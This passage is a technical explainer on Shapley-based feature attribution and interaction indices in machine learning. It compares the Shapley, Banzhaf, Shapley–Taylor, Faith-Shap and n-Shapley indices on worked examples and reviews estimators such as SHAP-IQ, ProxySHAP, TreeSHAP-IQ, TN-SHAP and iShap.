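The critics have since proposed a repair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that the scores go wrong because they count some sets of features they should exclude. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep the Shapley value but define the scores differently to try to avoid all the known problem cases. If the Shapley formula stays the same, the change must be in v.

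A simple version of this idea sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Every relevant feature then receives a positive score, and an irrelevant feature always receives zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. For OR at (1,0), the scores are 1 and 0. In the example where x₃ selects between x₁ and x₂, x₃ now receives 1/6. The disadvantage is that v no longer reflects probability, so a set that makes the prediction 99% certain still has a value of 0.

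*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes the usual Shapley scores as lacking rigour and recommends logic-based methods for high-stakes decisions. The objection is strongest when someone uses a score to decide whether a feature was necessary for a particular prediction. For measuring interactions, the zero score of x₃ is the more serious problem, and changing v does not fully solve it because each feature still gets only one score.

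## Separating interactions from single-feature contributions

Shapley values do not show whether features interact, since x₁ OR x₂ can have the same Shapley values as an additive predictor. They also do not show which features interact, because a predictor with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 subset terms but only n Shapley values.

Two predictors of four binary features, f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and g = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, both return 2 at the instance (1,1,1,1). With a fixed baseline of zeros, every feature has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both predictors, even though x₁ interacts with x₂ in f and with x₃ in g.

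A list of single-feature contributions can mislead even when it looks plausible. *Beyond TreeSHAP*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, explains a tree model's estimate for a house at latitude 37.8 and longitude −122.44. Latitude has a positive Shapley value, but most of it comes from an interaction with longitude. The value therefore mainly reflects the house's exact location rather than how far north it is.

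Features with nearly identical SHAP values often seem to interact differently with the other features. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled features according to whether the other features amplify their effect, make it redundant, switch it off, reverse it or leave it unchanged. Across eight real data sets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The exact share depends on the thresholds used to assign the labels.

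### Subset terms of a three-feature AND

Interaction indices score groups of features as well as single features. To compare these indices, let f = x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃, evaluated at (1,1,1) with a baseline of (0,0,0). The subset value is 1 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise, so each Shapley value is 1/3.

The most direct index is the raw subset terms m(S), from which Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the Shapley value. Here the triple's term is 1 and all the others are 0. Subset terms preserve everything in v, but the list is long, with 1,023 terms for ten features.

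A pair's term, D_ij(∅), also describes only one context, in which no other feature is known. For the AND, the term for x₁ and x₂ is 0, although their pairwise difference is 1 once x₃ is known. That effect appears in the triple's term, so an analyst who looks only at pairs will miss it.

Most other indices shorten the list by averaging over contexts or by scoring only groups up to a highest order k, the number of features in the largest group scored. Shapley's axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine a unique index for single features, but *Faith-Shap* notes that their natural extensions to groups do not. There are therefore several indices, each of which adds another requirement or drops one of the four.

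### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens dropped efficiency in 1999. Their index generalizes the pairwise difference to a group S in a context T,

D_S(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(T ∪ L),

and averages it over contexts. With s features in S and t in T, the Shapley interaction index is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} [t!(n−t−s)!/(n−s+1)!] × D_S(T).

The weights come from a random order, as they do for the Shapley value. The members of S form a single item, which is shuffled with the remaining features. I(S) is the average of D_S over these orders, computed each time for the features that come before that item. In the AND, x₃ comes before the pair {1, 2} in half of the orders. D_S is 1 in those orders and 0 in the others, so I({1,2}) = 1/2.

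The index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. The score of a pair of features i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always known, minus the Shapley value of i when j is never known. In the AND of x₁, x₂ and x₃, x₁ receives 1/2 if x₂ is always known, because x₁ and x₃ then form a two-feature AND, and 0 if x₂ is never known. The score of the pair x₁ and x₂ is therefore 1/2.

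Without efficiency, the scores do not divide up the prediction. The single features receive 1/3 each, the pairs 1/2 each and the triple 1, for a total of 3.5, although the prediction changed by only 1. The total is too large because each term m(W) contributes m(W)/(|W|−|S|+1) to every subset S of W, so one interaction is counted many times. The index is suitable for comparing pairs, but not for stating what share of a prediction a pair explains.

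### SHAP interaction values and their negative main effects

The SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* introduced, restore the total. They form a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Each pair has two cells, and each cell holds half of the pair's Shapley interaction index:

Φ_ij = I({i,j})/2 for i ≠ j, and Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ_{j≠i} Φ_ij.

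Every row adds up to a Shapley value, so the whole matrix adds up to the change in the prediction. Anyone comparing a single cell with another index should double the cell's value first.

For the AND, each off-diagonal cell is 1/4. The diagonal cell, which people usually call the main effect, is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. Yet no feature of the AND lowers the output in any context, and learning one feature alone doesn't change the output.

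The negative number comes from counting the triple's interaction more than once. Each of the three pairs has a difference of 1 when the third feature is known, so each receives 1/2, and together they receive 3/2 from a term worth 1. The main effects must therefore sum to −1/2, or −1/6 per feature. For x₁, the Shapley value includes 1/3 from the triple's term, and subtracting the two pair cells, which total 1/2, leaves −1/6.

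The excess grows with the number of features in the interaction. A pure interaction of magnitude 1 among t features adds 1/t − 1/2 to each of their main effects. With ten features, the pairwise terms sum to 5 and the main effects sum to −4.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this behaviour using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect main effects of 1. They give the SHAP main effects as 1 − c/3, but their own formula yields (1 + c/3) − c/2 = 1 − c/6. The main effects therefore turn negative when c exceeds 6, not 3, but the objection still holds.

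A negative main effect can also reflect what a feature does alone. In the *Faith-Shap* experiments, a language model classified a review containing the words "Never forgot" as positive. Each word had a negative score, which makes sense because both sound negative alone, while the pair had an interaction of +0.818. Computing v({i}) − v(∅), the feature's effect on its own, is a simple way to check whether a negative main effect is of this kind. This difference is 0 for the AND, so the −1/6 there does not reflect a feature's individual effect.

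### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended this correction to groups of any size. The n in the name is the highest order, written k here. For a group S of at most k features, the score is

Φᵏ(S) = Σ_{T⊇S, |T|≤k} B_{|T|−|S|} × I(T),

where B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in number theory. These are the coefficients that make the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) at every order.

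The n-Shapley values of order 1 are the Shapley values. Those of order 2 are the SHAP interaction values with the two cells of each pair added together, so for the AND, each single feature gets −1/6 and each pair gets 1/2. At order 3, each single feature gets 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/6 = 0, each pair gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the triple gets 1. At the full order, n-Shapley values always equal the raw subset terms.

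Increasing the order thus moves gradually from the shortest explanation to the complete one. The drawback is that a score is meaningless without its order, because the same pair scores 1/2 at order 2 and 0 at order 3. Some software and papers call the method k-SII. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) compute the Shapley interaction index and note that k-SII scores follow directly from it.

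### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and add an interaction distribution axiom. If a function consists of one pure interaction, groups smaller than both that interaction and the highest order must receive nothing from it. This leads to

- m(S), if S has fewer than k features
- (k/n) Σ_{T⊆N∖S} D_S(T)/C(n−1,t), if S has exactly k features.

The Shapley-Taylor index assigns all interactions among more than k features to groups of size k, the largest groups it scores. Its name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and puts the rest into a remainder. Groups smaller than k correspond to the derivatives at the point where no features are known, and groups of size k correspond to the remainder.

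At order 2, each single feature of the AND receives 0 and each pair receives 1/3. The result differs from the Shapley interaction index because the two members of a pair now have separate places in the random order, and the context contains only features that come before both. The feature x₃ comes before both x₁ and x₂ in a third of all orders, rather than in half as with that index.

A single feature's score is easy to interpret because it is the effect of learning that feature first. But it doesn't measure the feature's effect when other features are already known. If a task needs two people, for example, each person would score zero, however much they add to a team.

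Dhamdhere and colleagues also applied the index to a random forest that predicts house prices. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that their interaction had the opposite sign to their main effects. The researchers suspected that correlation between the features caused this. But they removed a feature by replacing it with its training mean, a fixed baseline, so correlation could have contributed only by affecting what the forest learned.

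### Faith-Shap

*Faith-Shap* treats an explanation as an approximation of v. It looks for scores E(T), for groups of at most k features, whose sum over the subsets of S comes close to v(S) for every S:

minimize Σ_S μ(S) × [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤k} E(T)]².

The sum must be exact when no features are known and when all features are known. For every other subset S, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (n−1)/[C(n,s)·s·(n−s)]. These conditions follow from requiring the fit to satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, and with k = 1 they give the Shapley values.

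For the AND at order 2, symmetry gives every feature the same score a and every pair the same score b. The scores must sum to 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. When only one or two features are known, the true value is 0. The approximation is a with one feature known and 2a + b with two. These six sets have equal weight, so the best fit minimizes a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6. The pair score is then 1/2.

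The negative main effect therefore comes from balancing two errors. The fit is too low by 1/6 when one feature is known and too high by 1/6 when two are known. Shapley–Taylor is exact with one feature known but too high by 1/3 with two, so its total squared error is twice as large.

Faith-Shap gives the same scores as n-Shapley values here, but only because the AND has three features. For an AND of four features, at order 2, Faith-Shap gives each single feature −1/5 and each pair 3/10, while n-Shapley values give −1/4 and 1/3.

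### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

I_B(S) = (1/2^{n−s}) Σ_{T⊆N∖S} D_S(T).

For the AND, a pair has two contexts, with differences of 0 and 1, so its score is 1/2. A single feature has four contexts and makes a difference in one of them, so its score is 1/4. The scores do not add up to the prediction, even if only the single-feature scores are summed.

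The index instead stays consistent when an analyst merges two features into one. Merging x₁ and x₂ leaves a two-feature AND, in which the merged feature scores 1/2, the sum of the two original features' scores. This is useful when the division into features is somewhat arbitrary, as with words or image regions.

*Faith-Shap* also describes a version called Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all subsets equally when fitting v. It approximates v well on average, but at order 2 its scores for the AND sum to 7/8 instead of 1.

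The results for the AND are as follows. Each total counts every pair once and includes the triple where the index scores it.

| Index | Single feature | Pair | Triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset terms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.25 |
| SHAP interaction values | −1/6 | 1/2 (two cells of 1/4) | none | 1 |
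| n-Shapley values, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |

The Shapley values give no basis for choosing between the last four rows. In each row, splitting every pair's score equally between its two features gives single-feature scores that satisfy Shapley's four axioms, so the result is always the Shapley value, here 1/3.

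### Why the indices can disagree about the sign

At order 2, every averaged pair score is a weighted average of the same pairwise difference D_ij(T), and the indices differ only in how much weight they give to contexts of each size. For a predictor with 11 features, the formulas give these weights:

| Pair score | No others known | 1 other | 4 others | All 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
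| Shapley interaction index | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Banzhaf | 0.2% | 1.8% | 24.6% | 0.2% |

In an example from *Faith-Shap*, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. If enough take part, each participant adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair of participants reduces it by 0.1 because they may not cooperate. The pairwise difference is +1.9 when nobody else takes part, −1.1 when one other person does, and −0.1 when two or more others do.

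Four reasonable indices disagree on the sign of the pair interaction for the same function. The score is +0.10 for Shapley–Taylor, 0 for the Shapley interaction index, −0.09 for Faith-Shap and −0.11 for Banzhaf. *Faith-Shap* argues that the score should be close to −0.1. That is right for someone managing a team of six, but someone deciding whether two people should start the task would care more about the +1.9.

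Dhamdhere and colleagues chose an example that favours their own index, Shapley–Taylor. A majority function of three features returns 1 when at least two are known. The pairwise difference is +1 when the third feature is unknown and −1 when it is known. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3, while the other three indices give 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider 0 unreasonable for a function that depends so heavily on combinations, but it is a correct average of two opposite effects. Because strong interactions in particular contexts can average to zero, an analyst who finds a zero should check the separate differences before concluding that the pair is additive.

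### Functional decomposition and additive models

The indices so far explain one instance. If an analyst computes the subset terms at every possible input, each term becomes a function of the features in its subset, and together these functions rebuild the predictor:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_N(x).

Statisticians call this a functional decomposition. It requires v(S) to depend only on the values of the features in S, as it does under both marginal and conditional removal. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that such functions v and functional decompositions correspond one to one.

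A predictor does not have a unique decomposition of its own, so the removal rule selects one. With a baseline of zero, x₁x₂ is a single pair term. With a baseline of 1/2 for each feature, the same function becomes

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2),

which has two main effects and a smaller interaction at (1,1).

A generalized additive model of order k is a predictor that can be written as a sum of components, each depending on at most k features. Order 1 allows any curve for each feature but no interactions, and order 2 also allows interactions between pairs of features. For such a predictor, the n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor scores and Faith-Shap scores of order k all equal the components of the decomposition, so the explanation truncated at order k reproduces the predictor exactly.

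Bordt and von Luxburg proved this for marginal removal. They also proved it for conditional removal when the features are independent, because correlation between features can add a pair term. They tested the result on an additive model of commuting data, using the default version of Kernel SHAP, and the estimated Shapley values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

When the predictor contains interactions among more features than the explanation allows, the explanation has to assign them to the terms it includes. The table shows where an order-2 explanation puts a pure interaction of size 1 involving t features.

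| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | With t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t−1) | −0.40 and 0.11 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t−1)] | 0 and 0.02 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t−2)/[t(t+1)] | 6/[t(t+1)] | −0.15 and 0.05 |

All three rows add up to 1, so a correct total is no evidence that the truncation is harmless. A better test compares the explanation with subset values that it does not have to match. When two features of the AND are known, the true value is 0, but the order-2 scores add up to 1/6 for n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap and to 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor.

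Large interactions are common in ordinary models. Bordt and von Luxburg computed full decompositions for four kinds of classifier on data sets with few features. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions of very high order. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also had a high average order, although they were often less accurate than a purely additive model. Their predictions are still easy to explain by showing the neighbours that determined them. People may therefore still be able to understand a model with high-order interactions, even though a list of its interaction scores will be long or inexact.

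### Choosing an index and a highest order

The pairwise difference in a particular context is enough to show whether two features interact there, for example whether two symptoms reinforce each other once the patient's age is known. This doesn't require an averaged index. A predictor with only a few features also has few enough raw subset terms to examine them all, which avoids the problems of truncation.

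The Shapley interaction index is a good choice for ranking pairs by their average interaction when each context size should count equally. The Banzhaf index is better when each individual context should count equally, or when features may later be merged. Neither index can be used to claim that a pair accounts for a given share of the prediction, such as 30%.

SHAP interaction values suit someone who has already reported Shapley values and wants to show how much of each one comes from pairs of features. Shapley–Taylor is preferable if readers will interpret a main effect as what a feature does alone, as most people would. Faith-Shap suits questions about what the predictor would return with other features missing, because it is optimized to approximate those values.

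An interaction score also needs to be read alongside its single-feature terms. Oh points out that x₁ AND x₂ at (1,0) has the same pairwise score as x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), which is −1/4 for independent fair inputs. But the inputs of the OR are redundant, while in the AND the inactive x₂ cancels the effect of x₁. The two cases can be distinguished by their single-feature terms, which are 1/4 for x₁ and −1/4 for x₂ in the AND, but 1/4 for both inputs in the OR.

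Order 2 is a sensible highest order to start with. It gives 55 scores for ten features and 210 for twenty, while order 3 gives 175 and 1,350. To check whether order 2 is enough, an analyst can compare its sums with v(S) on a sample of known sets, and compute order 3 to see whether the lower-order scores change. If they change as much as they do for the AND, where the pair scores fall from 1/2 to 0, the pair scores at order 2 mostly reflect larger interactions.

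*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) bounds the error that inaccuracies in v can cause. If every subset value is accurate to within ε, a Shapley value can be off by up to 2ε, a pair's Shapley interaction index by up to 4ε and a triple's by up to 8ε. Bordt and von Luxburg saw this effect in practice with a checkerboard function, which consists only of an interaction among all the features that define the board. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but a precise estimate needed prohibitively many samples.

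Using too few samples also produced interactions that did not exist. In a nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting data, 500 samples per subset value produced spurious effects of orders 4 and 5, some of which disappeared with 5,000. Using all 133,549 training rows changed the overall results very little further, though many of the small higher-order scores were still imprecise at 5,000. Before interpreting a high-order score, an analyst should check whether it persists with more samples.

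## Estimating and reporting interactions among many features

Computing an exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index requires the values of all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, so each extra feature doubles the computation. Sampling avoids this, but each sampled pairwise difference takes four predictions, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| | 10 features | 30 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
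| Subset values for an exact result | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |
| Pairs | 45 | 435 | 4,950 |
| Predictions for 1,000 sampled differences per pair | 180,000 | 1.74 million | 19.8 million |

With ten features, the exact calculation takes less computation than this much sampling, even if each subset value averages 100 predictions. With 30 features, one prediction per subset value and 1 millisecond per prediction, the exact calculation takes about 12 days and sampling takes half an hour. With 100 features, sampling takes five and a half hours for a single instance, and an exact calculation is infeasible unless an algorithm can use the predictor's structure.

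### Sampling pairwise differences

The 2010 sampling algorithm for single features extends easily to pairs. To estimate the Shapley interaction index of features i and j:

1. Choose a context size from 0 to n − 2, with equal probability, and then a random set T of that many other features.
2. Draw a row of data to supply values for the removed features.
3. Get four predictions, with T known together with both features, only i, only j, and neither.
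4. Combine them into a pairwise difference, repeat, and average.

For the Banzhaf interaction index, step 1 instead includes each other feature with probability 1/2.

For a pair in the three-feature AND, with a baseline of zeros, the pairwise difference is 1 in half of the draws and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 1/4, so keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 16,600 draws, or 66,000 predictions, while the exact calculation takes eight predictions. In the worst case, pairs also need more draws than single features. If the output is a probability, a pairwise difference can lie between −2 and 2, so its variance can reach 4, compared with 1 for a single feature.

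Permutation sampling gives more pairwise differences per prediction. In a random order of all the features, each pair of adjacent features has the features before it as its context. One order of n features therefore gives n − 1 pairwise differences from 2n subset values, or about two predictions per difference.

SHAP-IQ uses every sampled subset value for every pair. A subset value enters a pair's estimate with a plus sign if the known set contains both features or neither, and with a minus sign if it contains exactly one. The number of predictions doesn't depend on the number of pairs, but the estimates are noisy. Suppose a predictor of ten features always returns 1, and the sampled sets have sizes from 0 to 10 with equal probability. For the pair i and j, each draw of the empty set adds 1.2 to the total, each draw of {i} subtracts 12.2, and each draw of {i, j} adds 55. These amounts cancel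 on average but rarely in a finite sample, whereas direct sampling would return exactly zero every time.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove an upper bound on this noise. When the Shapley interaction index of a group of s ≥ 2 features is estimated from m sampled sets, the variance is at most proportional to n^(s−1)/m times the square of the largest subset value.

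### Regression on sampled subsets

KernelSHAP-IQ estimates all the scores together by weighted regression. Each sampled known set is one row of a table that has a column for every feature and every pair. Each entry is 1 if the known set contains the feature, or both features of the pair, and 0 otherwise. As in Faith-Shap, the regression finds the scores whose sums come closest to the subset values, but it uses only a sample of subsets, with weights that depend on the index.

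If a predictor has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, a regression of this kind can recover every score without sampling error once it has enough different subsets. But it needs at least as many subset values as there are unknown scores, which is difficult with many features. At order 2 there are 465 unknown scores for 30 features and 5,050 for 100. At order 3 there are 166,750 for 100 features.

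### Proxy models and their correction

SHAP-IQ is noisy because its errors scale with v itself. Subtracting a function that resembles v would leave smaller numbers to sample, provided that we know the interactions of the subtracted function exactly. ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues propose, uses a second model for this purpose:

1. Sample known sets and compute their subset values.
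2. Train a boosted tree model, the proxy, to predict these values. Its inputs are n switches that record which features are known.
3. Calculate the proxy's interaction scores exactly from its trees.
4. Subtract the proxy's outputs from the true subset values, and estimate the interactions in these residuals with SHAP-IQ's formula.
5. Add the two sets of scores.

The indices are linear, so the score for v equals the score for the proxy plus the score for the residual.

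Step 3 is fast because a leaf's contribution depends only on the switches along its path in the tree. Suppose a leaf contributes 1 when x₁ and x₂ are known and x₃ is not. The pairwise difference of x₁ and x₂ is 1 without x₃ and 0 with it, so the leaf adds 1/2 to their Shapley interaction index. It adds −1/2 to each of the two pairs that include x₃, and nothing to any other pair. Summing over the leaves gives the exact index for the proxy.

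Step 4 removes the proxy's bias but brings back some sampling noise, so it can increase the overall error. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled sets is far above n^(k−1) for scores up to order k. In their tests on tabular data, the correction improved pairwise Shapley scores for up to 90 features if the budget was large. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with large budgets.

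### How well ProxySHAP performed

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 data sets, including tables, images, text, molecular graphs and synthetic functions. The data sets had from about a dozen to 1,776 features, and most results are averages over 30 explained instances. They compared ProxySHAP with permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ (which reuses samples after sorting them into strata) and ProxySPEX (an earlier method with a tree proxy). They measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores.

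At equal budgets, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ could have lower error on pairwise interactions when the budget was large and there were slightly more than 30 features, as in the data sets on soybean diseases and student dropout. For data sets with more than 1,000 features, a proxy with 2,000 shallow trees worked much better than the default of 100 deeper ones.

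Two aspects of the tests favour ProxySHAP. For every tabular data set with more than 25 features, the predictor was a boosted tree model, chosen because its exact scores are easy to compute. A tree proxy should imitate such a predictor well. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persisted for other predictors, including neural networks and synthetic functions of 70 and 90 features. They also ran ProxySPEX with the same default trees as ProxySHAP instead of its usual tuned ones. This isolates the difference between the two methods, but it may understate how well ProxySPEX works in practice.

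Another experiment tested explanations of how CLIP, a model that scores the match between an image and a caption, combines image patches with words. It used 200 image–caption pairs, with 60 to 72 features each, and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Exact scores were unavailable, so the experiment added or deleted features in order of estimated importance and recorded how CLIP's output changed. ProxySHAP gave better results for its running time than ProxySPEX and the regression method originally used for this task. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the results.

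The shapiq library implements all five rival estimators and includes stored subset values for benchmark image and text models. Thies and colleagues built their experiments on shapiq and published the ProxySHAP code in a separate repository. The estimators are not interchangeable, because permutation sampling covers only the Shapley interaction index, while KernelSHAP-IQ also covers Banzhaf interactions. Analysts who use the library should therefore report the index, the estimator and the number of model calls along with the scores.

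### Exact values for tree ensembles

If the predictor is itself a tree ensemble, sampling and proxies are unnecessary. TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm by Muschalik and colleagues, computes exact Shapley interaction indices of any order in a single pass through each tree.

When no features are known, each leaf contributes its value times the share of training data that reaches it. Learning feature i multiplies this contribution by qᵢ. This factor is 0 if the instance fails any split on i along the leaf's path. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the product of the data shares at those splits. The leaf's pairwise difference is its current contribution times (qᵢ − 1)(qⱼ − 1). A feature that isn't on the path has a factor of 1, so it has no interactions in that leaf.

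A tree for x₁ OR x₂ can split on x₁ and then, if x₁ is 0, on x₂. The leaf for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 has a value of 1, and a quarter of the data reaches it. At (1,1), its factors are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so its pairwise difference is 1/4 × (0 − 1) × (2 − 1) = −1/4. The other leaves contribute nothing, so the total is the familiar −1/4.

TreeSHAP-IQ is exact only under the removal rule it assumes. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that took each one. This path-dependent rule can give an additive predictor a nonzero interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 equally often and match in 90% of the data, and a tree that returns x₁ + x₂ splits on x₁ first. At (1,1), the subset values are 1 with nothing known, 1.9 with x₁ known, 1.5 with x₂ known and 2 with both known. The pairwise difference is 2 − 1.9 −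 1.5 + 1 = −0.4, whereas marginal removal gives 0.

The Shapley values in this example are 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂. A tree that splits on x₂ first makes the same predictions, but its Shapley values are swapped. Shapley values computed with the path-dependent rule therefore depend on the tree's structure as well as its outputs.

Exact results are also possible for tree predictors under marginal removal. Reaching a leaf then requires some features to come from the instance and others from the row of data that replaces removed values, so the formula for ProxySHAP's trees also applies to the predictor's own trees. Thies and colleagues calculated the true scores for their larger tabular data sets this way, using 50 rows of data.

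### Tensor-network surrogates

A tensor network represents a very large table as a product of many small ones. The table of 2ⁿ subset values may compress well in this form, and the interactions of the compressed version are easy to compute. TN-SHAP, by Heidari and colleagues, computes a pair's index with 4(n − 1) evaluations of the network, or 396 for 100 features. Each evaluation sets the switches of all the other features to the same number t, which can lie between 0 and 1. The pairwise difference is then a polynomial in t, and its coefficients give the total over all contexts of each size.

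This calculation is exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate only approximates the predictor. Heidari and colleagues tested this approximation on a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten inputs. They used about 250 model calls to fit a surrogate that also served for nearby instances. They then compared the surrogate's scores with the network's exact scores by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

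| Scores | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.175 |

The surrogate is excellent for single features, mediocre for pairs and almost useless for triples. The figures for KernelSHAP-IQ are puzzling, because ten features have only 1,024 subsets, and a regression on 1,000 of them should come close to the exact answer. The two calculations may have differed in more than sampling error, for example in how they removed features. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that TN-SHAP is as accurate as KernelSHAP-IQ. TN-SHAP was much faster, however, taking about 4 milliseconds per instance for pair scores, or 69 including a share of the fitting time, compared with 633 for the regression.

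Heidari and Rabusseau adapted the method to predictors whose inputs are graphs, such as molecules, by giving the tensor network the same shape as the graph. They report a cosine similarity above 0.99 with as few as 50 model calls, though this result is for the Shapley values of single nodes, not for interactions. They use the surrogate's R² on subsets outside its training data to gauge how accurate its scores are. Anyone who publishes interactions from a surrogate should report this R², though a surrogate can fit well overall and still give poor higher-order scores. In one of Heidari and colleagues' synthetic tests, a surrogate with an R² of 0.80 on its training data had an R² of 0.96 for single-feature scores, 0.90 for pairs and 0.74 for triples.

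### Reporting fewer terms by grouping features

Accurate scores are of little use if there are too many to read. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes from ten features. A full decomposition of one prediction covers 1,024 subsets and has 751 nonzero terms. Temperature has a term of −702 by itself and +259 with season, and it also appears in hundreds of larger groups. The Shapley values are easier to read, but they implausibly show winter raising demand and a moderate temperature lowering it.

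iShap divides the features into groups and gives each group one score. In this example, it found two groups of interacting features. One combined season, temperature and humidity, because the day was dry and fairly warm for winter. The other combined weekday and wind speed, because it was a Saturday with little wind.

iShap looks for groups G that minimize

[Δ(N) − Σ_G Δ(G)]² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group),

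where Δ(G) is again the change from the average prediction when only the features in G are known. The squared term is large when interacting features are in different groups, and the penalty λ discourages large groups. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1,1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, some of the options are:

| Groups | Squared error | Pairs that share a group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four single features | 4 | 0 | 4 |
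| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 0 | 2 | 2λ |
| {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 6 | 6λ |

If λ is below 1, the best grouping is {1,2} and {3,4}. For x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, it is {1,3} and {2,4}, so the groups distinguish two predictors that have identical Shapley values.

There are 115,975 ways to group ten features and about 8.5 × 10²³ ways to group 30, so Xu and colleagues use a statistical test to narrow the search:

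1. Draw many known sets, including each feature with probability 1/2, and get one prediction for each set.
2. For each pair, sort the predictions by whether both features, only one of them or neither is known.
3. Use Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, to check whether the average pairwise difference is zero.
4. If it is significantly different from zero, connect the two features in a graph.
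5. Start with single features and keep merging the two connected groups that improve the objective most, until no merge helps.

The test uses the same predictions for every pair, so additional pairs need no extra model calls. An exact version of the search tries every grouping that the graph allows. Finally, iShap calculates Shapley values with the groups as players, so the scores still add up to the change in the prediction.

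### What the evaluation of iShap found

Xu and colleagues generated functions of 4 to 100 features that were sums of products or sines over separate groups of features. iShap recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values did for up to ten features. With more features, the n-Shapley calculation exceeded a ten-minute limit. The statistical test raised iShap's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false groups, by 47% for the merging search and 20% for the exact search. It also cut their running times by 53% and 95%, respectively. However, every feature in these functions belonged to exactly one group, as iShap assumes.

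In another experiment, Xu and colleagues mixed the features of two real instances and used the explanations of both to predict the model's output for the mixture. On a credit data set, iShap reached an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for three other methods, including Shapley and n-Shapley values. This comparison also favours iShap, because iShap has no score for part of a group and Xu and colleagues redrew any mixture that split one. The test therefore leaves out the inputs for which grouping is least informative.

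Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken (2025) published a later version under the same title, with a user study suggesting that people find iShap more interpretable and trustworthy. These findings are about perceptions, and people could trust a simple explanation even if it leaves out something important.

### What grouping loses

A group's score does not show how its members interact. With a baseline of zeros and a small λ, the functions x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ and 2x₁x₂x₃ both produce the group {1,2,3} with a score of 2 at (1,1,1). In the first function, x₁ and x₃ do not interact, but they end up in the same group because both interact with x₂ and each feature can belong to only one group. Xu and colleagues list support for several interactions per feature as future work.

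iShap can miss some interactions completely. The function x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ has two interactions at (1,1,1,1), but they cancel in the total, so four single features give a squared error of zero and iShap forms no groups. The t-test can also miss interactions because it averages over contexts with equal weight, as the Banzhaf interaction index does. For the three-feature majority function, the pairwise differences are opposite and average to zero, so the graph has no connections.

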